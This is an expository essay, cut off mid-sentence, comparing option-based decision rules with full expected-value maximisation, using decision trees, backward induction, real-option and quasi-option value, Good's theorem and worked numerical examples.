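# Judging actions by the choices they leave open, compared with maximising the value of consequences

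## Decision trees, later choices and what "consequentialist" means

Sequential decision theory studies how to choose when further choices will follow. An action has results, and it also affects what the agent can do afterwards and is likely to do. For example, accepting a job brings a salary but lets other offers lapse, and signing a one-year lease secures a flat but means that moving out within the year costs money. The usual advice in economics, and in a good deal of ethics, is to pick the act whose consequences have the highest expected value. That advice does not settle how an act's effects on later choices count towards expected value, or whether they need separate mention.

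According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Savage's and Jeffrey's classical theories of rational choice apparently concern a "one shot only" decision, or static problem. They therefore give limited help with sequential problems, which contain a series of decisions and are usually drawn as trees.

### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the parts in their current form. At a choice node the agent picks a branch. At a chance node an event outside the agent's control picks it, with a fixed probability for each branch. The agent follows branches from node to node until it reaches an outcome, where the tree stops. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node, including nodes that the agent may never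 get to. (Tarsney writes "strategy" for this, and other authors write "policy".)

A tree and a plan together fix a probability for each outcome. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of a plan $s$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(s) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\,u(x)$$

Utilities determine how an agent ranks gambles as well as outcomes. If three outcomes have utilities 7, 5 and −3, an agent who maximises expected utility is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, since 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−3) = 5. As Tarsney points out, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, whether generous, selfish or bizarre.

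### One tree and three rules

Here is a small tree with exactly those three outcomes. Act A yields 5 and leaves no further choice. Act B yields 3 and leads to a second choice, between a further 4 and a further −6. There is no chance node. Payoffs add up along a path, so A comes to 5, B followed by the 4 comes to 7, and B followed by the −6 comes to −3. This method is standard. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, likewise summarises everything relevant along a path as one consequence at the end of it.

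Should the agent take A or B? That depends on which of three rules goes by the name of maximising value.

Someone might count only what each act yields before the next choice. This is now-or-never maximisation, and it selects A because 5 is more than 3. Or she might compare complete plans, find that "B, then the 4" has the highest total, and choose B as the first step of that plan. Or she might use what decision theorists call sophisticated choice, which means predicting what she will do at the second node and choosing the best act given that prediction. If she would take the −6, then B is worth −3 to her and A is better.

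| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Act selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now-or-never maximisation | 5 | 3 | A |
| Follow the best plan | 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | B |
| Sophisticated choice, if she would take the −6 | 5 | 3 − 6 = −3 | A |
| Sophisticated choice, if she would take the 4 | 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | B |

Often she won't be sure what she will choose at the second node. Let $p$ be the probability that she takes the 4. Then B is worth 3 + 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 3, which is more than A's 5 only when $p$ is above 0.8. By this rule, an agent who gives herself a 70 per cent chance of choosing well at the second node should take A, even though B followed by a good choice would be best.

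Following the best plan also does not distinguish naive from resolute choice. A naive chooser starts on B because 7 is the biggest number in the tree, without asking whether she will carry the plan through. If she then takes the −6, she finishes with −3, the worst outcome available. A resolute chooser starts on B for the same reason, but later takes the 4 because that was the plan she adopted, and finishes with 7, ten units more.

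The numbers record how she evaluates the outcomes now. By the second node she may be tired, mistaken or tempted, or may want something else, and so take the −6. Cohen and Timmerman use a similar case in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. A guest could accept an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding and stay sober, which would be best, but a guest who accepted would get drunk and ruin it, which is worse than declining. Cohen and Timmerman hold that every form of consequentialism has to take a stance on such facts about what an agent would freely do. This issue divides "possibilists", who look to the best the guest could do, from "actualists", who look to what the guest would do.

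Much formal work avoids the issue by assuming that the agent will go on maximising. Tarsney defines the value of a subtree (the part of a tree that begins at some node) as the highest expected utility available in it, and says explicitly that this is the value of arriving there on that assumption. Under the assumption, following the best plan and choosing sophisticatedly select the same acts. Both are then full maximisation, which means choosing the act with the highest expected utility when the value of every later choice is included. Backward induction finds that act by solving the tree from its last choices to its first. Without the assumption, "the value of every later choice" could refer to the choices the agent could make or to the choices she will make. Hammond complains about a related habit in decision theory of collapsing a problem spread over time into a single choice of plan,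 when real decisions leave people free to change their minds.

It also matters a great deal that the agent makes the later choice. If a fair coin toss between the same two payoffs replaced that choice, B would be worth 3 + ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = 2. There would then be no later choice to dispute, and A would be better under every rule in the table.

### Three ways an act changes later action

"Effects on later choices" covers three different things, and arguments about options go wrong when they run them together.

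An act can change which options are available later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes the standard example from Homer. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and resist his later attempts to get free. Similarly, suppose the agent in the small tree can delete the −6 branch before she takes B. If she chooses sophisticatedly and would otherwise have taken the −6, the deletion raises the value of B from −3 to 7, so a smaller menu (the set of options from which she will choose later) is worth ten units to her. For an agent who values B by the best plan, the deletion is worth nothing, because B was already worth 7. In general, deleting a branch at a choice node can never raise the best total an agent could get from there, but it can raise the total she will get.

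An act can instead leave the later options unchanged but affect what the agent will know or prefer when she chooses. A patient who has a test before deciding on treatment has the same treatments to choose from, but a better idea of which one suits her. The same encyclopedia entry describes a worker who wants to save for retirement but prefers to spend the money each time a chance to save comes close. She can join a scheme that deposits part of her pay automatically, charges a heavy penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still spend the money, but the scheme makes spending less attractive and so changes which option she will prefer. A promise to a friend could have the same effect if she hates breaking promises.

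Finally, an act can change which option the agent later takes without changing the options or their payoffs. The entry describes the view of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen that adopting a plan can affect what it is rational to do later, even when the plan alters none of the payoffs. Derek Parfit gives an example of a cruder method, in which a householder facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He could still open the safe, but no threat will now get him to do it, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

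The boundaries are not sharp, since a large enough penalty works much like a missing option, and one could describe the drug as a change of preference. The distinction still matters for any rule based directly on options. B leads to two later options and A leads to none, so a rule that counts options favours B, whether the agent would take the 4 or the −6. Such a rule is affected by changes in the menu but not by the other two effects.

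### Two senses of "consequentialist"

All three rules in the table depend only on consequences, so they are all roughly consequentialist as the term is used in ethics, but only one is consequentialist as the term is used in decision theory.

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that moral properties, above all the rightness of acts, depend only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates this view from the other claims that make up classical utilitarianism, such as hedonism (only pleasure and pain count) and agent-neutrality (the ranking of outcomes is the same from every point of view). This definition is broad enough to include a theory on which acts are right because they increase the number of goats in Texas. In the narrower version relevant to this comparison, rightness depends on the *value* of the consequences, and the right act is the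 one with the best consequences.

That formula needs care when further choices follow. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, notes that it makes no sense if taken literally, since only the act a person performs has any consequences. If you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub, going to the pub has no consequences. The formula has to mean the consequences each act *would* have if someone performed it. Hájek doubts that there are facts of that kind, because so much that would have followed depends on chance. One repair he considers replaces the single hypothetical history with probabilities, like those at the chance nodes of a tree. But a tree does not supply probabilities for the agent's own later choices, so anyone who wants them has to add them, as with $p$ above.

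A theory could decline to count what happens after a later choice. The encyclopedia entry sketches a position close to this, "proximate consequentialism", which would judge an act only by the consequences that no later voluntary act separates from it. Suppose you give a friend a set of steak knives, and the pattern on them reminds her of something dreadful her husband did, so she stabs him. Most people, and the law, would say that her act caused the death and yours did not, because her voluntary act came in between. If proximate consequentialism also treated the agent's own later acts as intervening, it would come close to now-or-never maximisation. As far as the entry's author knows, nobody has developed the position. Traditional consequentialism instead counts everything for which the act is a necessary condition.

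Decision theorists use "consequentialist" in a different sense. Hammond applies it to patterns of behaviour across decision trees. A tree's feasible set contains every probability distribution over consequences that some plan in the tree would produce. Behaviour is consequentialist in Hammond's sense if any two trees with the same feasible set lead to the same chosen consequences. The order of the choices and the number of steps must therefore make no difference.

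The small tree shows how demanding this is. A second tree, with a single choice among 5, 7 and −3, has the same feasible set. An agent who chooses the best plan and carries it out gets 7 from both trees and passes Hammond's test. An agent who uses now-or-never maximisation fails, because she gets 5 from the two-step tree and 7 from the one-step tree, where there are no later choices for her to ignore. A sophisticated agent who would take the −6 at the second node also gets 5 from the two-step tree, so she fails too, assuming that she would take the 7 if she could have it in one move. She fails even though she judges each act by the value of what would follow from it and predicts her own choices accurately.

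In other respects the decision theorist's sense of "consequentialist" is very weak. The essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses a condition close to Hammond's, that an agent's behaviour in a scenario depends only on the list of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) open to it. An agent that always picks the same action satisfies this condition, and so does one that picks the action whose expected value is nearest to 12. A moral philosopher would not recognise either as pursuing the good. Hammond needs further conditions, of consistency and continuity, to derive expected utility maximisation.

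Both senses depend on what counts as a consequence. Amartya Sen argued that even a very broad notion of consequences leaves a gap between judging acts only by their results and a morality that considers results among other things. Hammond replies that one can always close this gap by including whatever was left out, such as a violated right, in the description of the outcome. He accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if there is no limit on what can be included. It has content only relative to some fixed list of things that matter, and he would rather people argued about what belongs on that list.

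Suppose someone thinks an outcome worth 7 is better when she chose it over one worth −3 than when she had no alternative. A decision theorist can include this difference in the description of the outcomes. A tree with a second choice and a tree without one then have different consequences, so Hammond's condition no longer requires the same result from both. The *Decision Theory* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same move for people whose choices between gambles break the rules of expected utility. If the description of winning nothing includes the regret of having passed up a sure prize, the violation disappears. The entry also notes the standing worry that such redescription could make any behaviour fit the rules.

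### What makes an act right, and how to decide

A rule can serve as a criterion of right action, which determines which acts are right, or as a decision procedure, which people use to decide what to do. The same rule need not serve as both. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus of pleasures before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick thought that the end that makes acts right need not be the end people consciously aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but golfers do not calculate forces before a shot.

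Ord's (2005) thesis on this distinction, *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, begins with the charge that consequentialism defeats itself, because a person who tries to apply it may quite predictably produce worse outcomes than if she had applied some other moral theory. The usual reply is that, under consequentialism, people should decide in whatever way will lead to the best outcome, and need not keep calculating which act leads to the most good. Ord observes that texts on consequentialism typically mention this reply only briefly, although it might entail that a consequentialist should give up calculation altogether. Critics object that a criterion loses its force if nobody consults it. The common answer is that people can still use it to choose among decision procedures and improve the ones they have.

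Decision trees make it hard to avoid distinguishing a criterion of right action from a method of deciding, because nobody can draw the whole of a realistic tree. Hammond's example is chess, where an optimal plan exists but it is inconceivable that anyone could find it. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) deals with truncated trees, which stop before the outcomes, so the agent has to put a subjective value on continuations that she has not mapped. The number of good moves she would still have is a plausible stand-in for the missing branches. She could use it all her life while believing that options have no value beyond the outcomes they lead to. So even if paying attention to options is a good habit, that does not show that options belong in the criterion. And a criterion that included them would not oblige anyone to think about them while deciding.

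### The question and four answers to it

The question, then, is whether a rule that explicitly counts an act's effects on later choices ever selects a different act from a rule that maximises the expected value of consequences. Against now-or-never maximisation the answer is plainly yes, as the small tree shows. Against full maximisation it is much less clear, and it may depend on what goes into the outcomes, on whether one counts the choices the agent could make or those it will make, and on whether the rule is a criterion or a procedure. Four views compete:

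- Full maximisation already counts later options, because it values each act by what the agent can go on to get from it, and a separate allowance for options would count them twice.
- Having options is valuable in itself, so that a menu can be worth more than the best thing on it, even if the agent would never take the rest.
- Options are insurance: an agent that does not know what it will want later has reason to keep a wider menu until it finds out.
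- One can measure the range of outcomes that an act leaves open and pursue that range directly, without first deciding what each outcome is worth. Keeping one's options open is among the goals that, as Tarsney reports, some researchers expect to be useful to agents with almost any final aim.

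## The view that full maximisation already counts later options

Defenders of full maximisation hold that a decision rule need not count an act's effects on later choices separately, because the act's expected value already depends on them. Accepting a job is worth less if other offers lapse than if they stay open, provided there is some chance that the agent would do better by taking one of them up. The case for this view is mostly mathematical, and the result is exact but rests on several assumptions about the agent.

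### The value of a node

Backward induction gives every node of a decision tree a value, working back from the outcomes:

- An outcome $x$ is worth its utility: $V(x) = u(x)$.
- A chance node is worth the probability-weighted average of its branches: $V(n) = \sum_i p_i V(n_i)$.
- A choice node is worth as much as its best branch: $V(n) = \max_i V(n_i)$.

Full maximisation values a choice node by the best option available there, so arriving at a menu that offers 7 and −3 is worth 7. Adding an option worth 4 changes nothing, while adding one worth 9 raises the value to 9. An act therefore gets credit for an extra option exactly to the extent that the agent could do better with it.

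*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses the example of a walker in the Lake District who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. Taking the waterproof is worth 10 to him if it rains and 15 if it stays dry. Leaving it behind is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The newspaper costs 1. The example gives no probabilities, so suppose that the chance of rain is 50% and that the forecast is always right.

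Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof and leaving it are both worth 12.5. With the newspaper, he would choose between 9 and 4 if the forecast is rain, and between 14 and 19 if it is dry. He would take the better option each time, so the two choice nodes are worth 9 and 19. Buying the newspaper is therefore worth 14, and he should buy it. Under now-or-never maximisation, he would see a loss of 1 and no benefit from buying it.

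### Why backward induction finds the best plan

The walker could instead list every complete plan ("buy the newspaper, take the waterproof only if the forecast is rain", and so on), calculate the expected utility of each and pick the one with the highest. Decision theorists call this solving the problem in normal form. An extensive-form solution specifies what to do at each choice node as the agent reaches it.

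Listing plans soon becomes impractical. A tree with three rounds, each a two-way choice followed by a two-way chance event, has 21 choice nodes and so $2^{21}$ plans, more than two million. Backward induction needs 21 comparisons and gives the same answer, as one can prove by induction on the depth of the tree (the largest number of nodes on any path to an outcome).

The claim is that for any finite tree $T$, backward induction gives the first node a value $V(T)$ equal to the highest expected utility of any plan in $T$, and that taking a best branch at every choice node achieves this utility.

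A tree of depth 0 is a single outcome with nothing to choose, so the claim is true. Suppose the claim is true for all trees of depth $k$ or less, and consider a tree of depth $k+1$ whose first node leads to subtrees $T_1, \dots, T_m$.

If the first node is a chance node, a plan $s$ for the whole tree consists of one plan $s_i$ for each subtree, and

$$EU(s) = \sum_i p_i\, EU(s_i).$$

The agent can choose each $s_i$ separately, and no $p_i$ is negative, so she maximises the sum by maximising every term. By assumption, the best she can do in $T_i$ is $V(T_i)$. The best plan is therefore worth $\sum_i p_i V(T_i)$, which is the value backward induction gives a chance node.

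If the first node is a choice node, a plan picks one branch $i$ and then has the expected utility of its plan for that subtree. The best plan is worth

$$\max_i \max_{s_i} EU(s_i) = \max_i V(T_i),$$

which is how backward induction values a choice node. So the branch with the highest value is the first step of a best plan. Conversely, every best plan begins with a branch of that value, since a plan that begins with branch $i$ cannot do better than $V(T_i)$. That completes the proof.

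Ties between branches cause no problem, because each tied branch begins some best plan. One small difference is that a best plan can still contain foolish instructions for nodes the agent has no chance of reaching, whereas backward induction picks a best branch at those nodes too.

### What the proof assumes

The argument is short because it takes a good deal for granted:

- *Fixed utilities.* The same function $u$ values outcomes at the start and at every later node, which rules out an agent whose preferences will change.
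- *Foreseen updating by conditionalisation.* When the agent learns $e$, her new probability for any event is her old probability for that event given $e$, and she knows in advance that she will update this way. Otherwise $EU(s_i)$ in the chance-node step would use different probabilities from those she has at the start.
- *Perfect recall.* At each node the agent knows where she is in the tree and what she has learned. If the walker is going to forget the forecast, he has to do the same thing in both kinds of weather, and the newspaper leaves him with 11.5.
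- *Later maximisation.* The agent will take a best branch at every later choice node. If she won't, $V(T)$ is what she could get, which may be more than she will get.
- *No evidential link between choices.* What she chooses at one node is not evidence about chance events or about what she chooses elsewhere, as it might be if someone had predicted her choices. Huntley and Troffaes make a related assumption, act-state independence, and leave its failure outside the scope of their paper.

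The proof also relies on expected utility. In the chance-node step, a better plan for one subtree improves the total regardless of the plans for the others, and rules that don't average over probabilities can lack this property. Huntley and Troffaes credit Seidenfeld, Machina and Jaffray, among others, with showing that the normal and extensive forms can recommend different choices when the decision rule isn't expected utility.

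Their own paper studies subtree perfectness, the requirement that the solution of a subtree not depend on the tree around it. For example, someone who plans to turn down scones and then choose ice cream over cake should also choose ice cream when cake and ice cream are the only options. They prove that subtree perfectness is sufficient for backward induction to work, but not necessary. Backward induction can also work for some agents who do not maximise expected utility because they cannot rank every pair of gambles.

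Given the assumptions, though, the view is a theorem, so a critic has to reject one of the assumptions or argue that the utilities at the ends of the branches leave out something that matters.

### The Bellman equation and utility along the way

Economists and engineers usually write the recursion for problems in which payoffs arrive at each stage. It then takes the name of Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s:

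$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \delta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff of act $a$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the act leads to state $s'$, and $\delta$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later payoffs. $V(s')$ already takes into account everything the agent can do from $s'$ onward. Now-or-never maximisation drops that term and compares only the immediate payoffs.

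The equation adds up utilities over time, which can look like a reason to distrust the whole approach. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time*, objects that such a sum ranks a very long, barely tolerable life above a short, happy one. For example, eleven stages worth 1 each total more than a single stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every number ought to make no difference to what the numbers represent, but it reverses the ranking, giving the long life −11 and the short one 8. Averaging is no better, because it implies that adding one miserable stage worth −5 to a happy life of six stages worth 10 each is better than adding three acceptable stages worth 3 each.

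Schwarz concludes that utility should be assigned to the whole sequence of stages, and should measure the agent's preference for that sequence over others. A defender of full maximisation can accept this, because the view doesn't depend on adding up stages. Its best-known equation does add them up, but the proof above assigns utilities only to the ends of paths, without assuming that those utilities are sums.

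### Developing land now or later

The view is easiest to test on a case where ignoring later options gives bad advice. An owner can irreversibly develop a piece of land, with equal chances of a profit of 100 and a loss of 60. If she waits one period, she will learn which it would be and can then decide whether to develop. Her discount factor is 0.9.

| Course of action | Expected value |
|---|---|
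| Never develop | 0 |
| Develop now | ½ × 100 + ½ × (−60) = 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then develop | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Wait, learn, and develop only if it pays | 0.9 × ½ × 100 = 45 |

Now-or-never maximisation compares 20 with 0 and develops. Full maximisation compares 20 with 45 and waits.

Now-or-never maximisation is a real practice. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) criticises the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" for not properly accounting for the value of waiting. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) discusses the milder mistake of replacing uncertain future benefits with their expected value even though better information is coming. He admits that generations of benefit-cost analysts, including himself, have done this. In the land example, an analyst making this mistake would see that she could postpone the project,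 but she would value postponement at 18 and so develop now for 20.

The value of waiting is 50 times the discount factor, so the owner should develop at once if the discount factor is below 0.4. Keeping options open is therefore not always best under full maximisation.

Suppose now that a buyer offers 47 for the land, today only. An owner who fully maximises sells, because 47 is more than 45. Another owner, impressed by the value of flexibility, might reason that waiting is worth 45 and also keeps her options open. Because the chance to wait raised the value of the land from 20 to 45, she adds a bonus of 25, arrives at 70, and turns the offer down. She loses 2 in expected value, and would lose 24 if the offer were 69. The 45 already included the value of everything she could do with the land after waiting, and her bonus counted it again.

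If the buyer would hold the offer open for a period, the owner should wait, then develop if the news is good and sell if it is bad. This plan is worth 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 47) = 66.15. The option to sell later adds 21.15 to the value of waiting, and the recursion includes that amount without any special allowance for flexibility.

### A correction to a faulty rule

The bonus of 25 would have been right if the owner had added it to the 20 from developing now, since the sum is the value of her opportunity. Environmental economists came to think about their own version of the idea in a similar way. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the "quasi-option value" of preserving a natural area when development is irreversible and information about its consequences will arrive later.

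Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development. An analyst who ignores learning compares 18 from waiting with 20 from developing, and develops. A notional tax of 27 reduces the value of developing to −7. Waiting is then better by 25, which is also the true difference between waiting (45) and developing (20), so the analyst correctly chooses to wait even though she still ignores learning.

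They were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, and agreed with him that quasi-option value is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately". It is an output of a properly structured analysis, not an input. They contrasted it with existence value, the value people put on a place being there, which is a separate benefit. An analyst who has already allowed for what she will learn does not need to correct for quasi-option value. This is the double-counting argument in its original setting, and it comes from one of the people who introduced the concept.

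The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann call learning "independent" when it does not require development, as with biological research into the medicinal properties of plants, and "dependent" when it does, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

Suppose the owner of the land learns nothing by waiting, but would learn everything by developing a tenth of it, with gains and losses in proportion. The trial plot alone has an expected value of 2. If it succeeds, she develops the rest a period later, which adds 0.9 × ½ × 90 = 40.5. The total is 42.5, against 20 for developing everything now and 18 for waiting. A rule that favoured leaving the land untouched because development is irreversible would favour the wrong option here. Full maximisation selects the trial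 plot because it values each option by what the owner could do afterwards, given what she would know by then.

### Two quantities called option value

Anyone who states the value of waiting as a separate number has to specify which definition they are using. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give one in their 1994 book, which treats investment opportunities like financial options. Another comes from the literature that began in 1974 with work by Arrow and Fisher and by Claude Henry. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) sets out both precisely.

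The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the most the owner can get if she may invest now or later, with learning, minus the most she can get if she must invest now or never. For the land this is

$$\max\{20, 45\} - \max\{20, 0\} = 25.$$

The quasi-option value is what waiting is worth with learning minus what waiting is worth without it:

$$45 - 18 = 27.$$

The 27 is also 0.9 × ½ × 60, the discounted expected loss that the owner avoids by learning in time that development would be a mistake. The two figures differ by 2 because postponing the project without learning anything would cost her 2. The Dixit-Pindyck value deducts that cost, while the quasi-option value measures only what the information adds if she is waiting anyway.

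Fisher claimed in 1997 that the two option values were equivalent. His derivation subtracts one maximum from another and cancels their common terms, which is valid only if waiting gives the maximum both times. In the land example, waiting is best with learning (45), but developing now is best without it (20 against 18). Mensink and Requate (2005) rejected Fisher's claim in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "postponement value", which are 27 and −2 in this example. Traeger treats this as a special case of a general formula that also covers projects the owner should start at once or never start.

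Traeger points out that a positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough to show that postponing is better, but a positive quasi-option value is not. If the discount factor is 0.3, waiting is worth 15 with learning and 6 without, so the quasi-option value is 9. The owner should still develop now, because that is worth 20, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. To decide using the quasi-option value, the owner has to add the value of postponing without learning, relative to never developing, and compare the total with the value of developing now. At the original discount factor, the owner compares 27 + 18 with 20. According to Fisher and Hanemann, Freeman mistook the quasi-option value, which is never negative, for the net benefit of preservation, which can be. In the example with a discount factor of 0.3, the net benefit is −5.

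The term "quasi-option value" has been used inconsistently from the start. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, quotes Arrow and Fisher's description of it as "a reduction in net benefits from development", and notes that later authors used the same name for the shadow tax. He would call the tax "quasi-option tax" and distinguishes it from the value of information in the problem as a whole. For the land, the value of information is 25, because an owner who expected to learn nothing would develop now for 20 rather than accept 18. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) also concludes that the value of information in the overall problem is distinct from the quasi-option value but sets a bound on it. In this all-or-nothing case it is a lower bound, so the quasi-option value of 27 could not have been less than 25.

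Each of these quantities is the difference between two expected values, at least one of which comes from a comparison that ignores some of what the owner can do or learn. None of them is therefore a value that full maximisation leaves out.

### Free information never lowers expected utility

The quasi-option value cannot be negative because of a theorem usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. If information is free, and getting it does not change the available acts or their payoffs, an agent's expected utility from getting the information before choosing is at least as high as from choosing straight away.

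The proof takes three steps. Let $a^*$ be the act that is best on the agent's present evidence, and let $e$ stand for something she might learn. Whatever she learns, $a^*$ will still be available, so the best act given $e$ is at least as good as $a^*$ given $e$:

$$\max_a E[u(a) \mid e] \;\ge\; E[u(a^*) \mid e].$$

Multiply both sides by the probability of $e$ and add up over everything she might learn:

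$$\sum_e P(e) \max_a E[u(a) \mid e] \;\ge\; \sum_e P(e)\, E[u(a^*) \mid e].$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right-hand side, $E[u(a^*)]$, is the expected utility of choosing now. Fisher derives the same inequality from the fact that the maximum is a convex function. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the maximums is therefore at least the maximum of the averages. For the land, before discounting, the average of max(100, 0) and max(−60, 0) is 50, while the maximum of the averages is 20.

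Looking first is strictly better only if the agent might learn something that would change her choice. Suppose the owner waits for a survey that has probability $q$ of being right, whether the result is good or bad. If $q$ is 0.6, development still has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 after a bad result. She would develop whatever the result, so the survey is worth nothing to her. If $q$ is above 0.625, she would not develop after a bad result, so the survey has some value, but not enough to make up for the delay until $q$ reaches about 0.653. If $q$ is 0.8, waiting is worth 30.6, compared with 20 for developing now.

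The theorem uses some of the same assumptions as the equivalence proof. The agent must update by conditionalisation and then choose the best act given what she has learned, and the act of looking must not be evidence about the matter in question. Under these assumptions, full maximisation gives an act credit for improving what the agent will know, even if her later options stay the same.

### Later choices among the states

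The equivalence proof assumes that the agent will choose well later. Schwarz describes a version of the view that does not need this assumption. In the classical one-shot theory, what an act leads to depends on the state of the world. Schwarz thinks the agent should treat her future self as she would treat a different agent. If she does, her later choices are among the things she is uncertain about, so they belong with the states. The outcomes include whatever matters to her now about the whole sequence of choices and its results. Every decision problem is then a one-shot problem.

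For the small tree in which A yields 5 and B yields 3 and then a further 4 or −6, the table of acts and states looks like this:

| | She would take the 4 | She would take the −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 5 | 5 |
| Act B | 7 | −3 |

The decision no longer involves a sequence, so ordinary expected utility applies and gives the same verdicts as sophisticated choice. A change to the menu alters the table's columns or entries, and a promise or penalty that makes the −6 option less tempting alters the probabilities.

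This is arguably the most robust form of the view. It covers all the ways an act can influence later action, including those that don't change which options are available. Anyone who proposes a further bonus for having the second choice has to say what the bonus represents. If it represents something the agent cares about, the entries in the table should already include it, and if it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to act on it.

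Schwarz's treatment requires the agent to have probabilities for her own future acts, and some philosophers think she should not treat these probabilities as given when the acts are up to her. It also changes what "already counts" means, because B's value in the table depends on what she expects to do next, not on the best she could do.

### Possibilities the agent has not foreseen

A recent model shows the view at work, along with one of its limits. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent who is unsure which causal model of the world is true. In each period she intervenes on some variables and observes the results. The same acts are available every time, so what she does now affects later choices only through what she learns. She values an act by its immediate utility plus its information value, which looks like the kind of separate allowance that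 the view rejects. The formula, however, is a Bellman equation in which the agent's beliefs play the part of the state:

$$\text{Val}(a,\mu) = E_\mu\big[\,u(a) + \delta \max_{a'} \text{Val}(a', \mu^a)\,\big]$$

Here $\mu$ stands for her present beliefs and $\mu^a$ for her beliefs after observing what act $a$ leads to. The information value is the continuation term of the recursion, so it enters the formula only once.

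But even a full maximiser can value only what she thinks she might learn. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe who perform a ritual before dawn every day because they are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. Missing a morning would prove them wrong, but they give that result no probability, so they see no information value in missing one and perform the ritual for ever. They are maximising fully, given their beliefs, but their decision tree has no branch for the discovery, so backward induction cannot count its value.

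Halpern and colleagues then consider an agent who suspects that her beliefs are incomplete without knowing how. She assigns probability $\xi(a)$ to act $a$ revealing something she cannot now describe, and a rough value $v^*$ to that discovery. Full maximisation over the tree she can draw would omit this explicit term for unforeseen possibilities. Rather than being added to the act's ordinary value as a bonus, the term enters as one more branch of a chance node, with weight $\xi(a)$, and everything else gets weight $1 - \xi(a)$.

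Suppose the landowner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that waiting will bring a discovery of that kind, which she values at 100. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5. If she instead added 0.1 × 100 to her original 45, she would get 55 and turn down an offer of 52 that she ought to accept.

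## The view that having options is valuable in itself

Some philosophers and economists think freedom of choice is good for its own sake, so a menu can be worth more than the best item on it. Under full maximisation, by contrast, an option the agent would never take adds nothing to a menu. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, separates the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role in helping people get better outcomes. Full maximisation already covers the instrumental role, so the dispute is about the intrinsic value.

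In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) offers a way to tell whether freedom of choice is valuable in itself or only for other reasons. The test compares letting someone choose whether to buy insurance, when she would choose to buy it, with forcing her to buy it. She is insured either way. If it is still better for her to have the choice, and nothing else about choosing explains why, then the freedom is valuable in itself.

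### A point for each extra option

Suppose act A leads to an outcome worth 10, and act B leads to a menu of outcomes worth 9, 4 and 3. Under full maximisation B is worth 9, so the agent should choose A. But suppose each option beyond the first is worth an extra point. B is then worth 9 + 2 = 11, so she chooses B and then takes the 9. Her outcome is one point worse than it would have been under A, and she never uses the two extra options.

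In general, this rule values a menu $M$ at

$$W(M) = \max_{x \in M} u(x) + b\,(|M| - 1),$$

where $|M|$ is the number of options on the menu and $b$ is the bonus for each extra one. In the example, the agent prefers B whenever $b$ is above 0.5. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, study mixed rankings of this general kind, which depend both on the agent's preferences over the items and on the freedom of choice that the menu offers.

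If all four outcomes were on one menu, each would come with the same bonus of 3, and she would take the 10. She takes the 9 only when A would close off a later choice. So she fails Hammond's test, because splitting the choice into steps changes what she gets. A defender of the bonus has to explain why options still open after the first choice count for more than options open when she made it. A natural answer is that freedom is good while a person has it, and once she has chosen A she has none left.

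### Ranking menus by the number of options

The best-known argument for counting options is a theorem from 1990. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask when one menu offers more freedom of choice than another, leaving aside how good the items are. Their ranking is transitive, so if one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, and that one at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third. They add three axioms, which van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains as follows:

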